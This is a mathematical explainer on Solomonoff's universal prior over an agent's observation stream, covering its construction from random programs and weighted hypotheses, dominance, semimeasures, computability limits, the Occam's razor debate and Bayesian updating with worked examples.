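# A universal prior over an agent's whole stream of observations: how it is built, how it updates, and what sets its learning speed

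## What is a prior over everything an agent will ever observe?

Induction is reasoning from what one has observed to what one has not. Bayesian probability theory describes it in terms of degrees of belief. An agent (anything that receives observations and forms expectations, such as a person, a robot or a program) starts with probabilities for what may happen and revises them as observations come in. The starting probabilities are its prior. In most applications, the prior covers one narrow matter, such as the bias of a coin or the share of patients who have a disease, and does not explicitly represent everything else the agent knows.

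In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), the American researcher Ray Solomonoff treated induction as the task of continuing one very long sequence of symbols that contains all the information the agent may use. He held that almost all problems of induction, and perhaps all of them, fit this form. Anything the agent knows about coins or diseases is either in the part of the sequence it has already seen or in its prior over the whole sequence.

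### One string for all the senses

Suppose a robot has a camera, a microphone and a thermometer. The camera takes grey pictures of 100 by 100 points and records the brightness of each point in eight bits, so one picture makes 80,000 bits. The robot writes the readings from the microphone and the thermometer as binary numbers of fixed length. It then joins everything end to end in an order its designer has fixed (picture, sound, temperature, then the next picture). This produces a single string of 0s and 1s, which anyone who knows the convention can split back into the separate readings. *Solomonoff induction*, an online reference article on Arbital, gives a similar example, in which a robot has three years of webcam pictures and must predict what it will see next. For a person, the code would have to cover the signals that reach the brain. Nobody has written such a code down, but the argument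 requires only that one exists at some finite resolution.

An agent's observation stream is everything it ever observes, coded in this way, and its history is the part it has seen so far. Problems that do not look like forecasting also fit this format. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of classification. If the history lists each object followed by its class and ends with a new object, classifying the new object means predicting the next symbol. Even an event in the distant past counts as a future observation if the agent has not yet learned about it.

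A stream prior gives every finite binary string x a probability P(x) that the observation stream begins with x. Ordinarily, the empty string has probability 1, and each string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit extensions, P(x) = P(x0) + P(x1), because a stream that begins with x must continue with a 0 or a 1. The prior assigns probabilities to finite beginnings because infinite streams often have probability zero. For example, any particular infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, even though its first ten tosses have probability 1/1,024.

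In *Notes on Scientific Method*, Solomonoff traces the approach to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who represented each possible universe as a string of symbols. With d kinds of symbol and strings of length n, there are d^n possible universes, and Carnap assigned a probability to each. He thought scientific laws were, strictly speaking, unnecessary, because these probabilities already determine the probability of any continuation. This is mathematically correct, as a case with two observations shows.

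### Conditioning on what has happened

In *Gruesome predictions*, Sven Neth (2026) imagines someone who will observe two emeralds, each green or blue. If 1 stands for green and 0 for blue, the possible streams are 11, 10, 01 and 00. One of the priors Neth considers gives them probabilities of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, respectively. Before any observation, the probability that the first emerald is green is P(11) + P(10) = 1/2, and the probability that the second is green is also 1/2.

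Now the first emerald turns out to be green. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than zero.

Seeing one green emerald raises the probability that the second is green from 1/2 to P(11) / P(1) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. An agent that learns by conditioning updates this way at every step. After a history x, it assigns probability P(a | x) = P(xa) / P(x) to the next symbol being a. The prior conditioned on the history is the agent's posterior.

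The calculation used only numbers that the agent held before it saw any emerald. Neth finds something "a bit alien" in this, because one would expect a reasoner to look at the evidence and then make up her mind, whereas the Bayesian has a policy for every possible body of evidence from the outset. As the history grows, the posterior changes but the prior stays the same, which the common phrase "updating the prior" obscures.

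### From forecasts to a joint distribution and back

The step from prior to forecast also runs in reverse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, shows this in *Priors as Mathematical Objects* with a program that watches red and white balls come out of an urn. After R red balls and W white ones, the program gives the next ball the probability (R + 1) / (R + W + 2) of being red, which is Laplace's rule of succession. The program contains no probability for a whole sequence, but one can get it by multiplying the successive forecasts. For red, white, white, red, red they are

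1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/60.

This is the chain rule of probability. In general,

P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁).

Doing the same for every sequence of ten balls gives a table of 1,024 entries, which can replace the program for sequences of that length. If the first two balls were white, the forecast that the third will be red is the sum of the 128 entries that begin white, white, red divided by the sum of the 256 entries that begin white, white. The two sums are 1/12 and 1/3, so the forecast is 1/4, the same as the rule gives for R = 0 and W = 2.

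The program and the table have the same number of free values. The program needs one forecast for each history shorter than ten balls, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such histories. The table has 1,024 entries, but they must add up to 1, so only 1,023 of them are free. The two forms correspond exactly except after histories to which the prior gives probability zero. Conditioning on such a history would mean dividing by zero, so the joint distribution does not determine the forecast.

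The 1/2 an agent gives to the first ball is therefore one of the 1,023 numbers in its prior and, as Yudkowsky insists, not the prior itself. A commenter under the essay remarked that statisticians would more often call the whole table a "model", and Yudkowsky allowed that this might well be right. Whatever it is called, a stream prior includes both what a statistician would call the prior over parameters and the assumption about how the data depend on them.

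### Strings and hypotheses

Hardly anyone reasons with tables of strings. People entertain explanations, find some more plausible than others, and drop those that fail. A hypothesis, in the sense that matters here, is a rule that gives probabilities to observation streams, and Rathmanner and Hutter point out that "model" and "environment" are two more names for the same thing. If the agent gives each hypothesis h a prior weight w(h), with the weights adding up to 1, then its probability for a string is the weighted sum of the probabilities under the hypotheses:

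P(x) = Σ w(h) × h(x).

The emerald prior is built from three hypotheses, each with weight 1/3: both emeralds are green, both are blue, or there is one of each in random order. The string 11 gets 1/3 from the first hypothesis and nothing from the others. The string 10 gets half of the third hypothesis's 1/3, which is 1/6.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the history. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior weight by the corresponding likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products so the new weights add to 1. After one green emerald, the sum is 1/3 + 0 + 1/6 = 1/2.

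| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Likelihood of a green first emerald | Product | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both green | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Both blue | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of each | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The second emerald is certain to be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the third, so the forecast for green is 2/3, as before. The two descriptions always give the same forecast. Under any hypothesis h, the probability that the next symbol after x is a is h(xa) / h(x), and the posterior weight of h is w(h) × h(x) / P(x). The product of these is w(h) × h(xa) / P(x), because h(x) cancels. Summing over the hypotheses gives P(xa) / P(x), which is the forecast that the string description gives directly.

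An agent unsure which of three accounts of an urn is correct can use a single distribution over sequences of observations. Yudkowsky builds it by giving each account's distribution a weight of 1/3 and adding them up. Conditioning the result on what the agent observes handles both the uncertainty about which account is correct and the uncertainty within each account, so the agent doesn't need a separate procedure for combining them.

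A set of weighted hypotheses determines the stream prior, but different sets can produce the same prior. For example, four hypotheses that each predict one exact string, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, give the same four probabilities for the emeralds. So does treating the colours as tosses of a coin of unknown bias and spreading the weight evenly over all biases from 0 to 1, which is how Laplace's rule arises. Agents who hold these three views will make identical forecasts about the two emeralds after every history, though they would describe their beliefs differently.

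### The uniform prior

With so little to go on at the start, an agent might reasonably treat all strings alike. There are 2^N strings of length N, so each gets the probability 2^-N. This uniform prior rules nothing out, since every history, however odd, has some probability. It also makes learning impossible. Whatever the history x of length N, the forecast that the next bit is 1 is

P(x1) / P(x) = 2^-(N+1) / 2^-N = 1/2.

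In *Inductive prior*, Yudkowsky considers a coin that lands heads thirty times in a row. An agent with the uniform prior learns nothing from these tosses and still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next one, while an agent that follows Laplace's rule gives it 31/32. Neth credits George Boole with noticing this failure to learn in 1854. The same fact underlies the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning, which state that all learning algorithms have the same expected accuracy under a uniform prior. Rathmanner and Hutter reject the theorems' premise that patternless data are as likely as orderly data, which they consider absurd for any real situation. Their objection is a reason to choose a different prior, but it doesn't change what follows from the uniform one.

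The failure looks stranger if we treat each string of length N as a separate hypothesis and give them all equal weight. Every new bit then refutes half of the remaining hypotheses, so the agent's posterior over hypotheses changes drastically with each observation. But exactly half of the survivors continue with a 1 and half with a 0, so the agent learns only about the past. As Yudkowsky puts it in *Inductive Bias*, such an agent does not even learn anything wrong.

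Neth's emerald prior is also a kind of indifference, because it gives equal weight to each possible number of green emeralds. A third kind gives equal weight to each possible number of "grue" emeralds, which produces the last row below. The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue". In the two-emerald case, an emerald is grue if it comes first and is green, or comes second and is blue.

| Equal weight on each | P(11) | P(10) | P(01) | P(00) | Forecast of green after one green |
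|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Number of green emeralds | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Number of grue emeralds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

All three priors give positive probability to every string. With the first, the agent learns nothing from a green emerald. With the second, it comes to expect another green one, and with the third, a blue one. So giving every string positive probability is not enough for learning.

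This is consistent with a result in Rathmanner and Hutter that a Bayesian mixture forecasts well in the long run as long as the true hypothesis has non-zero weight. Giving every finite string positive probability is a much weaker condition than giving positive weight to a hypothesis about the whole stream. The uniform prior gives the endless stream 111… zero weight, because the probability of its first N digits, 2^-N, shrinks towards zero as N grows. If one thousandth of the weight moves to the hypothesis "always 1" and the rest stays on the fair coin, the forecast of another 1 is about 0.75 after ten 1s in a row and above 0.999 after twenty.

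By the chain rule, the probability of a history is the product of the forecasts the agent made along the way. If that probability halves with every bit, the geometric mean of the forecasts is 1/2. Thirty 1s in a row have a probability of about one in a billion under the uniform prior and 1/31 under Laplace's rule.

Laplace's rule, however, takes account of how many 1s have occurred but ignores their order. If the observations alternate as 1010101010…, an agent that follows the rule never stops assigning a probability near 1/2 to a 1 coming next. After 101010101, which has five 1s and four 0s, it gives another 1 a probability of 6/11, even though the next digit in the pattern is 0. One could add a hypothesis for alternation, and then another for the next pattern, but a stream of everything an agent will ever observe may contain regularities that nobody thought to list.

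Solomonoff's prior includes every computable way of forecasting the stream and gives the simpler ones more weight. This report covers how to build such a prior when the list of hypotheses is infinite but the weights must have a finite sum, how a particular history changes it, and what sets the agent's learning speed. Participants in a 2010 online discussion disagreed over whether that speed is an adjustable setting of the agent or a consequence of the prior it started with.

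## How is a universal prior over observations built?

An agent with the uniform prior treats its observation stream as a series of coin tosses, so it learns nothing. In his 1964 paper, Solomonoff used the coin tosses as the bits of a computer program and took the program's output as the stream. A few random bits can make a computer print 1s forever or calculate the digits of π, so regular streams come up far more often than they would if the tosses themselves were the stream.

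Solomonoff proposed several versions of this idea but did not make them fully rigorous. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, gave exact definitions in 1970 and 1971, according to the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg's chapter *Solomonoff Induction* (2026).

### Random programs

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine can run the program of any other. Levin's definitions use a type called a monotone machine. It reads its input one bit at a time from left to right and cannot go back, and it writes its output the same way and cannot erase anything. Between these steps, it can calculate for any length of time in a separate working memory. So if the machine has printed 1101 after reading some input, its output on any extension of that input will also begin with 1101. The machine never has to halt, and a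 program of a few bits can make it print forever.

Now let a fair coin supply the input. A particular program p, of length ℓ(p) bits, comes up with probability 2^-ℓ(p), because each further bit halves the chance. Call p a minimal program for x if the machine's output begins with x once it has read p, but not when it has read only a shorter beginning of p. The universal prior is

M(x) = Σ 2^-ℓ(p), summed over all minimal programs p for x.

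Without the restriction to minimal programs, the sum would count some inputs more than once. If the machine prints x after reading a single 0, it also prints x on 00, 01 and every other input that starts with 0, but the probability of 1/2 that the first toss gives 0 already includes all of these.

The table illustrates the sum for an invented machine with five kinds of program. Its last four columns give what each kind contributes to M for the strings 1, 11, 111 and 110.

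| Input | Output | M(1) | M(11) | M(111) | M(110) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1s forever | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | 101010… forever | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110, then any bits | a copy of those bits | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| 1110 | 11, then nothing more | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1111 | 0s forever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 7/8 | 19/32 | 33/64 | 1/64 |

The minimal programs for 11 are 0, 1110 and 11011, with lengths of one, four and five bits, so M(11) = 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 19/32. The uniform prior gives this string only 1/4. The copying program can print any string of n bits from a program of n + 3 bits, so every string has a positive probability under M. Twenty 1s in a row have a probability of just over 1/2. A string of twenty bits that only the copying program can print has a probability of 2^-23, an eighth of what the uniform prior gives it.

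A universal monotone machine can imitate every monotone machine, whereas the invented machine has only five kinds of program. The universal machine's input begins with a description of the machine to imitate and continues with that machine's own input. The description has to mark its own end so that the universal machine can detect where the imitated machine's input starts. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, an online essay, gives one way to do this. If the description has five bits, its length in binary is 101, which has three digits. The input then starts with three 1s and a 0, followed by 101 and the five bits of the description. The machine counts the 1s before the first 0 to find how many digits the length has, then reads those digits to find how many bits the description has.

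On a universal machine, infinitely many programs print any given x, because one can always pad a program with useless steps. M adds up the contributions of all of them. The universal machine that defines M is called its reference machine, and a different reference machine gives a somewhat different M.

### A weighted list of hypotheses

A weighted average over hypotheses also gives the numbers in the table. The weights are 1/2 for "1s forever", 1/4 for "alternation", 1/8 for "fair coin", 1/16 for "11 and then nothing" and 1/16 for "0s forever". These hypotheses give the string 11 the probabilities 1, 0, 1/4, 1 and 0, respectively, so the weighted sum is 1/2 + 1/32 + 1/16 = 19/32, as before. The first bits of the input select a hypothesis, and any later bits supply the randomness it needs.

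When a universal machine reads random coin flips, the first flips spell out the description of some monotone machine, and the rest become that machine's input. Each monotone machine with random input is a hypothesis about the observation stream, so the universal prior M is a mixture of all these hypotheses, each weighted by the probability that the coin flips produce its description.

Levin showed that the hypotheses on this list are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure ν gives each string x a probability ν(x), with ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x). In an ordinary probability measure, the two sides are equal. The hypothesis "11 and then nothing" is a semimeasure but not a measure, because it gives 11 probability 1 and gives both 110 and 111 probability 0. A function is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can produce estimates of each of its values that never fall and that converge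 to the value. The algorithm doesn't have to compute how close each estimate is.

The second construction of the universal prior uses a list of hypotheses ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, … that an algorithm can generate, instead of random programs. Each hypothesis has a positive weight, and the weights sum to at most 1. The prior probability of a sequence of observations is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses assign to it. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive numbers have an infinite sum. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) uses the weight 2^-K(ν), where K(ν) is the complexity of the hypothesis ν.

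The complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output a description of it, where every program has to mark its own end. A string of a million 1s has a low complexity, while a typical result of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits. For a hypothesis, K is the complexity of its place in the list. No complete program is the beginning of another, so the events "the coin produces program p" and "the coin produces program q" exclude each other for any two different programs. The weights therefore can't add up to more than 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality.

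An upper bound on K(n) limits how fast the weights fall. Hutter's *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (2006) gives a bound of log₂ n + 2 log₂ log n, plus a constant. The weight of the n-th hypothesis is therefore at least 1/(n × (log₂ n)²), apart from a constant factor, which is about one in 400 million for the millionth entry. Some hypotheses much further down the list have far larger weights than this, because their position (2^1000, for example) has a short description.

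Researchers had long known that the two constructions agree up to constant factors. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) that the match can be exact. For every universal monotone machine, there is a set of lower semicomputable weights that gives exactly the same M, and for every such set of weights there is a matching machine. Choosing a reference machine and choosing prior weights over the list are therefore the same choice. Sterkenburg strengthened the theorem in *Universal Prediction* (2018) by showing that one fixed list of hypotheses is enough, with computable weights that add up to exactly 1. *Universal Prediction* also shows that the class of priors stays the same if the fair coin is replaced by any computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability.

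### Dominance

The most useful property of M takes one line to derive from the mixture. M(x) is a sum of terms w(ν) × ν(x), none of which is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

M(x) ≥ w(μ) × μ(x), for every string x and every hypothesis μ on the list.

This property, called dominance, means that M gives a history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it, however long the history grows. The uniform prior lacks this property, because its probability for a run of 1s shrinks towards zero as the run grows, while "1s forever" gives the run probability 1. On the invented machine, M never gives such a run less than 1/2.

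Taking logarithms turns the fraction into a fixed number of bits. The log loss of M on any string exceeds that of μ by at most -log₂ w(μ), which is K(μ) if the weights are 2^-K. On the string 110, the log loss is six bits for the invented M and three for the fair coin. The difference of three bits is the most that the coin's weight of 1/8 allows. Solomonoff's 1978 convergence proof uses this inequality. It shows that if a computable measure generates the stream, M's forecasts converge to that measure's forecasts with probability 1.

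For any countable list of hypotheses, one can form a mixture that dominates all of them. The proof doesn't depend on computers, programs or simplicity. Hutter points out that Levin's list is distinctive because its mixture is lower semicomputable and therefore appears on the list.

### Why no computable forecaster learns everything

A forecaster meant to learn every computable pattern cannot use a prior that a computer could calculate. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument for this in 1963, directed at Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof.

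For any forecaster F whose probabilities an algorithm can compute, we can define a stream in which the next bit is 1 if F gives 1 a probability of 1/2 or less, and 0 otherwise. F therefore never gives more than 1/2 to the bit that actually comes. The stream is computable, because a program can generate it by running F at each step and applying this rule. A hypothesis consisting of this program would forecast every bit with certainty, so its log loss would stay at zero, while F's log loss grows by at least one bit per observation.

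This version has a small gap, because a program can compute a probability to any desired precision but can't always determine whether the exact value is above 1/2. Hutter closes it by using approximations, so that F gives each bit of the stream a probability of at most a little more than 1/2. F's probability for the whole history still shrinks exponentially.

To produce a stream on which Laplace's rule of succession fails, the construction picks 1 whenever the rule gives 1 a probability of at most 1/2, and picks 0 otherwise. The rule starts by giving 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first bit is 1. It then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the second bit is 0. After 10, the probability is back at 1/2, so the third bit is 1. Continuing this way produces the alternating stream 101010…. A forecaster with an added hypothesis for alternation would also be computable, so the same procedure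 would produce a different stream on which it fails.

Putnam's argument also applies to a prior that Solomonoff considered in 1964, a mixture of all computable probability measures. This mixture dominates every computable measure, so it learns every computable pattern and therefore cannot be computable, as Solomonoff noted.

### The missing probability

The probabilities in the mixture of computable measures always add up, unlike those in M, but no algorithm can list exactly the computable measures. The same obstacle exists for ordinary functions. Suppose an algorithm could list exactly the programs f₁, f₂, f₃, … that return a number for every input. Then g(n) = f_n(n) + 1 would also be such a program, but it would differ from each f_n on input n, so it could not be on the list. Listing all programs is easy if the list includes those that run forever on some inputs. The contradiction then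 disappears, because g(n) has no value wherever f_n(n) has none.

Levin did the same for measures by including machines that may stop printing. On the invented machine, M(11) is 38/64, but M(111) and M(110) add up to only 34/64. The missing 1/16 is the probability of the program 1110, which prints 11 and nothing more. On a universal machine, every string x has some program that prints x and nothing more, so M(x0) + M(x1) is always smaller than M(x). The loss begins with the first symbol. One cannot simply remove the programs responsible because, as Wyeth and Hutter note in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), there is no way to determine which programs compute true probability measures.

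One way to read the probability a semimeasure loses is as the chance that the stream ends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on multi-agent learning, states that a semimeasure loses probability at a string x if and only if the string has a positive chance of stopping there. For an agent, the end of its observations might mean death, a reading that Martin, Everitt and Hutter take up in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

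Wyeth and Hutter offer another interpretation, in which the missing probability is a defect of the forecaster. The semimeasure then represents a set of probability measures, which philosophers call a credal set. It contains every measure that gives each event at least the probability the semimeasure gives it. Each measure distributes the missing probability differently among the continuations of x, and the agent does not choose between the measures.

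Normalising can also remove the loss. Solomonoff's method divides each forecast by the sum of the forecasts, so the probability that bit a follows x becomes M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)). Multiplying these corrected forecasts along a string gives a true probability measure. This measure is never smaller than M, so dominance still holds. The invented machine gives the following forecasts after the history 11.

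| Reading | Next bit is 1 | Next bit is 0 | Stream ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stream may end | 33/38 | 1/38 | 4/38 |
| Set of measures | 33/38 to 37/38 | 1/38 to 5/38 | – |
| Normalised | 33/34 | 1/34 | – |

Sterkenburg objects to the idea that the lost probability represents something like the end of the universe. He argues that if any problem of induction can be encoded as a binary stream, then the possibility of an ending should be encodable too, with a code reserved for it. He regards semimeasures as mainly a technical necessity. This view is more convincing because semimeasures arose from Levin's need for a list that an algorithm could generate, and that list included programs that stop producing output.

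For plain forecasting, the interpretation of the missing probability matters less and less. If a computable measure generates the stream, M's forecasts converge to that measure's forecasts, which add up to 1, so the missing probability shrinks towards zero. The interpretation matters more for an agent that acts. Wyeth and Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that uses a prior of this kind to choose its actions. Giving AIXI more general goals requires deciding what the missing probability means, because an agent might value the end of its stream very differently from a gap in its knowledge. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they find that credal sets can have better computability properties.

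### How close can a computer get?

An algorithm can approach M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds 2^-ℓ(p) to its estimate whenever it finds a minimal program p that prints x. On the invented machine, the estimate for 11 might go from 1/2 to 9/16 to 19/32 and stop there. On a universal machine, there is no general way to tell whether the estimate is final, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print something. The complexity K(x) can be approached from above, because the estimate falls whenever the search finds a shorter program for x, but again no general method can establish that the latest estimate is final.

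M's forecasts are harder to approximate than M itself. The probability that M gives to a 1 coming next is M(x1) / M(x). The estimates of both numbers keep rising, so the estimate of the quotient can move either way. It converges in the end, but no algorithm can produce guaranteed lower bounds that converge to the true value. Sterkenburg gives a short proof. If an algorithm could produce such bounds, we could use it to build a stream that starts with 1s and continues until the lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because M learns the stream 111…. We then add a 0, followed by more 1s until the bound again exceeds 1/2, then another 0, and so on. The resulting stream is computable, yet M gives a probability below 1/2 to infinitely many of its 0s. Since M learns every computable stream, no such algorithm can exist.

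Like the forecasts, normalised M is only computable in the limit. Sterkenburg asks why anyone willing to accept this should not mix all measures that are computable in the limit. That doesn't produce a forecaster universal for its own class either. Putnam's construction also applies to this larger class, and Hutter proved that no semimeasure computable in the limit dominates all measures computable in the limit.

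To use M, one has to stop the approximation at some point and issue a forecast. If the stopping rule is computable, the result is a computable forecaster, and by Putnam's argument there is a computable pattern it will never learn. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) suggested that effectiveness, by which he meant lower semicomputability, is more natural as a limit on the methods people can design than as a law about the world. On this reading, M would predict about as well as any possible method. In the 2026 chapter, he concludes that this reading fails because M's own forecasts do not meet the standard of effectiveness applied to other methods.

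### Does the universal prior justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. M gives short programs more weight than long ones, so strings with shorter descriptions get higher probability. Hutter presents the weights 2^-K as combining Occam's razor with a principle he attributes to Epicurus, which is to keep every hypothesis that is consistent with the data. This is a reasonable description of how M works, but M(x) is only roughly equal to 2^-K(x), and the two are not interchangeable because the chain rule holds for M but not for 2^-K(x).

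Some authors treat M as a justification of Occam's razor. The argument is that forecasters of Solomonoff's type prefer simplicity and are provably reliable in essentially every case, so forecasters that prefer simplicity are reliable. Sterkenburg finds this reasoning suggested in many writings on the subject, including the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi.

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* assumes that the world is the output of a program whose bits are uniformly random. Worlds with short descriptions are then more probable, without a separate assumption in favour of simplicity. The weight of a hypothesis here is the total probability of all the programs that encode it, so a hypothesis can also gain weight by having many long programs. But uniformly random bits already make each short program more probable than each long one, so much of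 the preference for simplicity comes from that assumption.

Sterkenburg's objection to the two-premise argument uses the theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter that Solomonoff's forecasters are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over lower semicomputable hypotheses with lower semicomputable weights. The first premise can therefore be restated as the claim that these forecasters assume the stream comes from a source of this type. Likewise, "in essentially every case" means "whenever the stream comes from a source of this type". The conclusion becomes that forecasters that make a certain assumption are reliable if the assumption is true, which holds for Bayesian mixtures over any countable list of hypotheses, with any positive weights.

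Learning depends little on giving simpler hypotheses more weight. If we swap the weights of "1s forever" and "0s forever" on the invented machine, the one-bit program prints 0s and a four-bit program prints 1s. An agent with this prior still learns a stream of 1s, because that hypothesis still has positive weight, and the bound on its extra log loss rises only from one bit to four. If we reversed the weights of the first million hypotheses on Levin's list, M would still dominate all of them.

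Whether shorter programs are always more probable also depends on the coin that writes them. If the coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of ten 1s has a probability of about 0.35, while the one-bit program 0 has a probability of 0.1. Yet with suitable universal machines, this coin yields exactly the same class of priors as a fair one. Sterkenburg attributes the reliability of these forecasters to dominance and finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds. In his view, the remaining practical advice is little more than to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether reaching it required so much math.

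In an infinite list of hypotheses, only finitely many can have a weight above any given threshold, so sufficiently complex hypotheses must all have small weights. Defenders can argue that this makes some preference for simplicity unavoidable, but it gives simplicity no special status. The same holds for any other ranking that puts finitely many hypotheses at each level, including one that starts with a million very complicated ones.

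Hutter has a better argument for the particular weights 2^-K. If a short program can compute a rival set of weights w′, or approach it from below, then 2^-K(μ) is at least a constant times w′(μ) for every hypothesis μ, and the constant depends only on the length of that program. So no simple rival can improve on the bound K(μ) by more than a fixed number of bits. This is a real advantage, although it is again a case of dominance, this time of one set of weights over others. It also concerns how much extra log loss an agent can incur while learning, whereas the Occam dispute is about whether the agent learns the pattern at all.

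## How does the posterior change as observations arrive?

With the universal prior M, as with any stream prior, the forecast that a symbol a follows a history x is a ratio of two prior probabilities:

M(a | x) = M(xa) / M(x).

An agent can reach the same number by keeping a weight on every hypothesis and revising the weights whenever a symbol arrives. If w(h | x) is the weight of hypothesis h after the history x, and h(a | x) is the probability h gives to a at that point, the revision is

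w(h | xa) = w(h | x) × h(a | x) / M(a | x).

The denominator is the agent's own forecast, the weighted average of the forecasts of all the hypotheses. So a hypothesis gains weight if it gave the observed symbol a higher probability than the agent did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. If it gave probability zero, its weight drops to zero and stays there.

A mixture P of three hypotheses is small enough to update by hand. The all-ones stream and the alternating stream 1010… each have prior weight 1/4, and a fair coin has prior weight 1/2.

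| History | P(history) | All ones | 1010… | Fair coin | Forecast of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.833 |
| 111 | 5/16 | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 0.9 |
| 1111 | 9/32 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 0.944 |

The forecast of a 1 is 0.75 for the first bit and, after a 1 arrives, 0.5 for the second. Before any observation, the probability that the second bit would be a 1 was already P(11) + P(01) = 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. The first 1 leaves this probability unchanged, even though it changes the weights of the hypotheses. Both patterns begin with a 1, so weight moves from the coin to the patterns in equal shares, and the two patterns disagree about the second bit.

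The second 1 rules out alternation. Under the coin hypothesis, this 1 had probability 1/2, the same as the agent's forecast, so the coin's weight stays at 1/3. The weight of "all ones" rises to 2/3, and each further 1 doubles its odds against the coin.

Updating three times on one bit gives the same result as updating once on three bits. Bit by bit, the coin's weight after 111 is

1/2 × (1/2)/(3/4) × (1/2)/(1/2) × (1/2)/(5/6) = 1/5.

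Updating once on the whole history gives a posterior of 1/2 × 1/8 divided by 5/16, which is 1/5, the same as updating in separate steps. By the chain rule, the numerators of the separate steps multiply to the probability the hypothesis gives the whole history, and the denominators multiply to P(history). An agent therefore reaches the same posterior whether it updates every second or once a year. Sterkenburg uses this equivalence to describe a mixture as a pool of forecasters whose predictions the agent combines, weighting each by how well it has predicted so far.

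The posterior after one stretch of history is also the prior for the next. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) suggests that personal priors could arise this way. A person would start from the universal prior, write out all their past experience as a string y, and forecast new data x with M(yx).

Conditioning M on the history can also be seen as discarding every program whose output disagrees with that history and scaling up the weights of the rest by the same factor.

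### Does the order of the observations matter?

The histories 110 and 101 contain the same symbols in a different order. In the three-hypothesis example, 110 rules out both patterns, so the coin has all the weight and the probability of another 1 is 0.5. The history 101 rules out only "all ones". Alternation gave 101 probability 1 and the coin gave it 1/8. Multiplying by their prior weights gives 1/4 and 1/16, so alternation ends up with 4/5 of the weight. Alternation predicts a 0 next, so only the coin contributes to the probability of a 1, which is 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.1.

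After any history with two ones and one zero, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 3/5 that the next bit is 1. Its prior gives a string with s ones and f zeros the probability s! f! / (s + f + 1)!, which is 1/12 for 110, 101 and 011 alike. Statisticians call a prior exchangeable if rearranging a string never changes its probability. An agent with such a prior needs to keep only the counts of ones and zeros. Its forecast for the next bit is the probability of the history with that bit added, divided by the probability of the history, and both depend only on the counts.

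No exchangeable prior can learn every simple pattern. The long histories 1010…10 and 0101…01 have the same counts of 0s and 1s, so an exchangeable prior must give the same forecast after both, yet the first pattern continues with a 1 and the second with a 0. M learns both streams, so it isn't exchangeable, and an agent that uses it has to keep its whole history in order. Even where order doesn't matter, M does almost as well as Laplace's rule. The rule is computable, so M's total log loss never exceeds the rule's by more than a fixed number of bits.

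With M, the probability of a 0 after n ones in a row also depends on how briefly n can be described. Laplace's rule gives that 0 the probability 1/(n + 2), which falls steadily as n grows. Hutter proves that M gives it 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor. The program "print n ones, then a 0" has to contain n, and some large numbers have much shorter descriptions than their neighbours. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that M therefore gives a 0 a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093.

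Hutter concedes that this looks odd but offers several defences. Some things do happen at special numbers, such as the software failures people feared on 1 January 2000. The spikes can't be too large or too frequent, because the probabilities M gives to a 0 after each run of ones have a finite sum. People also rarely know exactly how many sunrises or ravens came before, and averaging over the possible values of n would smooth the spikes out. That last defence doesn't work for an agent that has its whole observation stream on record.

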